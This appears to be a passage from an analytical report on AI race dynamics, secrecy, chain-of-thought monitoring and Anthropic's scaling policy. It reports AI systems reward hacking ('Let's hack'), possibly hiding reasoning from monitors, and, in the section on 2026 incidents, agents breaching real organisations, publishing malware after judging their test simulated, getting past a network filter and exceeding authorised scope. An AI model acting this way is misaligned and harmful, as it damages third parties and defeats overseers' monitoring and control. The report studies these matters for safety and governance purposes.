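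Distillation mostly spreads capabilities. A model trained on Claude's answers may pick up some of its refusals, but its developer doesn't receive Anthropic's monitoring systems. Refusals may also limit which capabilities spread. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if leading models rarely answer hacking requests, since their outputs would then contain few examples to learn from.

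### What remains of a four-month secret

Suppose two developers are level and the decisive system is 24 months away. One finds a method that speeds up its progress by 25% and keeps it secret for four months. In that time it makes five months' worth of progress at the old pace, while its rival makes four. The rival then adopts the method and needs 0.8 months to get to where its competitor was when the secrecy ended.

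If both continue at the same speed, the lead is still 0.8 months when the decisive system arrives. If the method is a one-off improvement that doesn't speed up later progress, the lead disappears as soon as the rival copies it, so the method affects who wins only if the leader finds it less than four months before the decisive system arrives.

The answer changes if early gains compound. A company with better models can use them in its own research, which would make its lead grow. A lead can also shrink, for instance because a follower avoids repeating the leader's failed experiments.

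| Monthly change in the lead once the secret is out | Lead after 20 more months |
|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 0.1 months |
| Stays the same | 0.8 months |
| Grows by 5% | 2.1 months |
| Grows by 10% | 5.4 months |

Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.075, which lets us convert these leads into risk. A lead of 0.8 months raises an even chance of winning to 51.5%. In the opening section's example of a careful leader and more dangerous rivals, this lowers total risk by only 0.0045. A lead of 5.4 months raises the chance to 60%, the figure the example assumed for exclusive use, and lowers total risk by 0.03. Both reductions leave out the harm from faster progress. Gan's assumption concerns commercial leadership, and a small lead could matter more in a race to a decisive system.

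The record so far doesn't suggest rapid compounding. If the open-weight lag had grown by 5% a month, it would have gone from three months to almost ten within two years. By Epoch AI's measure, it went from three months to four. Copying may have hidden some compounding. Epoch AI also expects that in the next few years leading companies will gain more from using their own models for research.

Compounding would help a careless leader just as much. Even if the lead doesn't last, the method brings the decisive system closer for both developers. If the 24 months were the time needed at the old pace, the leader would now reach it after 19.2 months and its rival after 20. Secrecy would have put the leader less than one month ahead, and both developers would have lost at least four months of safety research.

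### Who took up the safety part

Every developer that trains reasoning models gets a chain of thought that it can monitor, at least at first. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the case for doing so. Their position paper has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, but none from a Chinese developer.

They argue that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning. In a transformer, information passes through a fixed stack of layers, and the only way to return a result from the last layer to the first is to write a token. A long enough series of steps must therefore pass through the text. Models also tend to write in ordinary language because they learned from it. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward, and a second model reading this reasoning can flag it and block the action.

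A model could still keep the incriminating part of its reasoning out of the text, or do something harmful that takes little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as one imperfect layer of protection. They also warn that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor. Much more reinforcement learning might make the text drift from readable language, and rewards for short or inoffensive reasoning might make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. New designs could let models reason without writing anything down.

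OpenAI said from the start that it couldn't train its policies or users' preferences onto the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor it. DeepSeek's safety training, however, judged R1's reasoning as well as its answers. This could make the model safer, or it could teach the model to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues fear. People who download R1 can see all of its reasoning. DeepSeek also made the reasoning easier to read by rewarding the model for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. But the safety training may give outsiders less reason to trust what they read.

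Reasoning can also help models follow safety rules, a second safety use that companies find easier to sell. After OpenAI taught o1-preview to reason about its safety rules, the model responded safely to 93% of a set of difficult prompts, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. *DeepSeek-R1* rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

Open weights also limit safety measures, because a company can monitor a model that it runs on its own computers but not a copy on someone else's. AISI found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models did little to impede its hacking tests. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development without refusing. The Next Web describes the imbalance in its headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But some people who download these models use them for defence, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2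 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy way to start. Another language model judges whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer. The paper includes the prompt, so any developer can use the test, which reveals nothing about how to train a stronger model.

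The safety part can weaken even at a company that measures monitorability and noticed its value early. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. If only the careful leader in the opening section's example monitored its models, monitoring would have to cut that leader's risk by about 45% to offset the capability part. That would take very reliable monitoring, and developers have a commercial reason to prefer shorter, cheaper reasoning even if it is harder to monitor.

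## Whether a careful developer spends its lead on safety: Anthropic

Keeping a result private for a few months helps only if the leader stays careful and uses the time well. In the opening section's invented example, a careful leader's exclusive use of a capability gain lowered total risk from 0.250 to 0.242. What the leader does with the gain has a larger effect. If it also used its larger lead to halve its own chance of catastrophe, total risk would fall to 0.209. If it instead let that chance rise from 0.11 to 0.15, total risk would be 0.266, and the discovery would have done harm.

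Anthropic is the natural company to test this on, because it has argued most openly that careful people should build the most capable systems.

### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable that exist, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. Anthropic expects that if future models are very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

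Christiano's experience with debate gives this some support, since the method needed much larger models than he had expected. But a lot of safety research can be done on much smaller models. Anthropic's team found induction heads by studying mostly small transformers, and outside researchers used a model that anyone could download to show how easily safety training can be removed.

The argument also supports studying frontier models more strongly than it supports building them. An outside evaluator can test a model that another company trained, if the company allows it. Anthropic replies that research alone isn't enough, and that somebody has to know how to build the latest safety methods into real systems quickly.

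Anthropic conceded in the same essay that safety-motivated research could speed up dangerous technology, and said this was why it generally didn't publish capability research. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is probably the clearest case of Anthropic giving up a lead. While Anthropic waited, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and won most of the users.

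Critics reply that a company can't compete at the frontier without speeding up the race, because it puts more pressure on its rivals and gives investors another reason to fund them all. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, who all stand to gain from going faster. He also asks why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

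Later events support the first objection. In 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing (Anthropic, 2026). A company in that position may still be careful, but slowing down would now cost many people a lot of money.

The second objection has a partial answer. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly like its own within months, and that some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. Competition at the frontier can lead developers to copy a rival's safeguards as well as its capabilities. It is harder to say how much Anthropic sped up the race, because OpenAI and Google would have competed with each other anyway.

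### When extra capability pays for safety

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems their developers don't trust, has a more precise account of why a careful developer might turn capability into safety. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which has exactly the right values and beliefs but is under pressure. For example, a competitor might be a year behind, and the developer might think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. The developer is therefore willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and this amount is its safety budget.

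Redwood claims that making a careful developer more capable increases its safety budget, provided that the developer values each additional bit of progress less than the last.

The reasoning is easier to follow with some symbols, which are not Redwood's. Suppose the developer has a lead of L months and spends t of them on safety, keeping L − t. Write S(t) for the value of the safety work and V(L − t) for the value of the lead that remains. The developer's best choice is the point where one more month would be worth the same either way:

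S′(t) = V′(L − t)

If both values grow with the square root of the time given to them, the developer splits its lead evenly. With an eight-month lead, it spends four months on safety. A private discovery that adds four months to the lead adds two months of safety work.

Now suppose that every month of lead is worth as much as the last, which may be closer to the truth for a company selling a product. The developer then does safety work until another month of it is worth less than a month of lead, however long its lead is. If it spent four months on safety before the discovery, it still spends four afterwards and keeps the whole gain as lead. If a longer lead makes each further month more valuable, say because better models speed up the company's own research, the developer will spend less time on safety than before.

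The Armstrong race is the most favourable case because its leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin and uses all of its spare lead for precautions.

Redwood Research notes that the effect is weaker in practice than it looks, because capability advances spread between companies through products, hires, conversations and hacking. In the square-root example, once the rival also has the discovery, the lead returns to eight months and the time set aside for safety returns to four. Both companies will also reach dangerous systems sooner. A secret that lasts four months, as OpenAI's method for training reasoning models roughly did, could therefore allow some extra safety work, but only if the company does it straight away.

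The idea of a safety budget can still apply when the developer cares less about safety than the people pressing for it. For example, if valued employees who understand the risks threaten to quit, the company may accept safety measures up to some total cost and let those employees choose which ones. The budget then depends on how much pressure the employees can exert, and extra capability may not increase it.

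The idea fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. If it comes from employees with strong but poorly informed opinions, the company will do whatever placates them with the least effort. Regulators and outside risk assessors tend to ask for things they can check. Extra capability adds little safety at such a company, because the company has no general safety budget to enlarge. Redwood expects the future to contain both kinds of situation, so it matters which kind Anthropic's conduct resembles.

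### From a promise to pause to a promise to use a lead

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and each level has its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training, or delay releasing a model, whenever it could build more capable systems sooner than it could put the matching safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It planned to test for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power used to train a model grew fourfold.

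Anthropic allowed one major exception to its restrictions. The company could loosen them after consulting governments if, for instance, a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe by building AI recklessly. Ordinary competition didn't count, and according to a footnote, a model isn't acceptable just because other companies' models are equally dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written soon afterwards, calls the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

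The company replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to delay only in certain situations.

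| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and clearly no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary |
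| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The top row is close to a written version of the Armstrong leader's strategy, and it has the same weakness. Anthropic has promised no delay if the leading companies are level and one of them is careless, which is the situation where the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the current version of the policy states only an intent to "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. The 2026 policy also drops the promise to keep enough money for a pause.

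Even a company that wanted to meet these conditions would find it hard. Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, but developers often keep their best systems to themselves. This is the problem with hidden progress that Fudenberg and Koh identified. The second row requires strong evidence about *all* relevant competitors, so one secretive company is enough to keep it from applying.

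The change is still defensible. Anthropic had found its thresholds much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and newer models were available by the time it finished. Some of the security Anthropic had planned for later levels may be impossible for any one company to achieve, and governments had not stepped in as it had hoped. So the evidence that a frontier developer was supposed to gather didn't persuade many people, which weakens one of the reasons given in 2023 for being at the frontier.

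GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports a further justification in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it.

That incentive remains, though. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Meeting either condition can oblige Anthropic to delay. It also makes outside review compulsory if the company heavily edits the public version of its Risk Report, a document on the dangers of its models that it publishes every three to six months.

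In July 2026, Anthropic clarified what counts as doubling the speed of AI progress. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the speed, and automated researchers restore it. They have doubled the speed compared with what it would have been, but the threshold isn't crossed, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend may well stay steady. This is a fair way to detect runaway acceleration but a poor way to detect a lead, because a company in this position could be moving twice as fast as a rival without such tools and still have no obligations under this part of the definition.

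### Breaches, pauses and a call to slow down

Incidents in the summer of 2026 tested how Anthropic and OpenAI behave when something goes wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had deliberately switched off the models' usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment gave the models access to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that one model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

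A letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar, citing Anthropic's own account, says that the earliest breach happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mythos 5 had inferred that publishing the package would be a real attack if its environment was real, and then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the environment was simulated.

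Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this serious. It added new tests, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved without breaking the rules.

OpenAI's failure was larger. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that it had been attacked, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Neither developer's monitoring stopped the breaches, and each began investigating only after someone else had reported a problem.

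| Company | What it stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and some higher-risk training | The three breaches | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment, on its latest models | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The Hugging Face attack | Until 28 August |
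| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got past a network filter during training | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | No new date |

The August entries for OpenAI come from its own *Path to Astra* (2026) and from Axios. The Press Trust of India reported the 20 September network filter incident. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

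On this record OpenAI has held back more than Anthropic has, despite Anthropic's reputation. It may simply have had more to fix. But the GPT-6.1 decision stands out because it followed a test result, and a company that acts on a test is doing what Anthropic's original policy promised. (OpenAI had begun to roll out the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, less than a week after restarting its largest run, so its caution has been uneven.)

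Anthropic's August measures included some spending on safety. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review by METR, which had already reviewed OpenAI's incident. Those engineers would otherwise have been building commercial products. But these measures followed a public embarrassment, which fits a developer under outside pressure at least as well as it fits Redwood's reasonable developer.

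Anthropic's Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, gives evidence both ways. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for some uses from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the report's most serious disclosure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, says that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. When Anthropic named these filters as a success of its old policy in February, they had been off for the contractor chats for about nine months. Few companies would have published this about themselves, but the lapse still counts against calling Anthropic a careful developer.

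On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic unilaterally committed to letting in the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down.

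Embedded evaluators could make hidden progress visible to rivals, but they don't slow anyone down by themselves. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep going until they do, because in Gan's model slowing down alone does much less good than a common rule. An outsider can't tell this company apart from one that likes the idea of slowing down but expects it never to happen. The two would behave differently only if a workable agreement were available, or if Anthropic had a lead large enough to slow down safely by itself.

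### Automated research as a private gain

Such a lead is most likely to come from AI that does AI research. A company can benefit from this without publishing its method or releasing the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web reports that the company has no plans to release it. Holding back a release keeps a dangerous model away from the public, but if the company uses the model for its own research, it may get further ahead without slowing down.

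In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude works with a high level of autonomy while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a bias toward related models could have raised the estimate. A consistent bias would affect the 26% figure more than the increase since February, unless newer models also gave higher ratings to the same work.

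The 26% figure does not measure speed. If it is a share of working time, Claude's part now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 35% faster. But Claude also helps with the other 74%, so the true speedup could be higher, or it could be lower if people spend much of their time checking Claude's work. This is at least consistent with the Risk Report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The security specialist's commentary adds that Anthropic is less sure than before that the risk from automated research is low, because its models have reached the top of its best tests.

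Rivals have the same kind of gain, so it isn't clear that anyone is pulling ahead. In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

Automated researchers can also work on safety. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which Claude tried to fix ten alignment failures, which are cases of a model behaving in ways its developer doesn't want. The researchers used benchmarks and Petri, a tool that automatically probes a model for bad behaviour, to test Claude's methods for correcting each failure. They rejected any method that damaged a fixed set of other abilities.

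Anthropic calls the findings encouraging but lists several limits. The failures were narrower than those in real products. Some dangerous behaviour is so rare or so new that no benchmark for it exists, so an automated researcher has no score to improve. The accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The team also didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further reinforcement learning, and a developer that trains its models extensively would care most about this limit.

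Other developers could use the same procedure, because it requires little more than a capable model, a score to improve and a list of abilities to protect. An outside safety group could use it on a failure that companies neglect. A careless developer might adopt it too, since its fixes are meant to leave the product no worse, and a safety method would then reach a company that needs it. But nothing about the procedure is specific to safety. The same developer could replace the alignment benchmark with a programming test and would then have an automated capability researcher. Someone with a downloadable model could reverse the score and search for the easiest way to remove the model's refusals.

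Publishing the study probably did little to advance other companies' capabilities, because those with strong models are already trying to automate their research. The scarce resources are the models and the computing power. Anthropic had also published related work before, and its *Alignment Science Blog* lists an automated agent for safety training from March 2026. In effect, the company shares its safety procedure but keeps its best research model, Model 2 or its successor, for internal use. This is sensible as long as the company uses that model for enough safety work.

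### Ratings and signs to watch

Independent ratings put Anthropic at or near the top of AI developers, with a small lead at most. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and the grades predate Anthropic's new policy and the breaches of 2026.

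Grades can't be converted into chances of catastrophe. But in the opening example, the leader's exclusive gains reduced risk only once it was about three times as safe as its rivals, and two companies with the same grade don't seem that far apart. The gap between Anthropic and the companies near the bottom might be large enough. Whether exclusive gains reduce risk therefore depends partly on which rivals the leader is staying ahead of.

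Better evidence would come from what a company gives up.

| Sign that a lead is going to safety | What could be misleading | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| The company delays a release because of a test result | It may keep using the model internally | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; Anthropic held back the first Claude for other reasons |
| It slows down training while it is ahead | It may be short of chips or fixing an accident | The 2026 pauses all followed incidents |
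| It reports how much computing power and automated research go to safety | It can relabel product work as safety | Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to publish such a figure |
| Outsiders see everything relevant and can publish what they find | The company may choose friendly reviewers or edit the evidence | Both companies have promised embedded evaluators |
| It meets safety goals that it set in public | It may set easy goals or change them | Anthropic reported meeting two in April 2026 |

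The two goals in the last row show how much a goal's difficulty depends on its wording. Anthropic had promised to launch some ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on how long it keeps data. It did both, then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones. Starting a project is much easier than making a model hard to steal. Anthropic says that many of its goals need large efforts across the company, so they may well take people and chips away from other work, but outsiders can judge that only if they learn how many of each every goal used.

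Outside verification would make most of the other signs easier to trust. Anthropic has set fairly demanding terms for it. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, they see the full Risk Report except for legally protected information, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only after a model crosses the threshold for automated research, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, asks for one. By then the company could already have the kind of lead the review is supposed to check.
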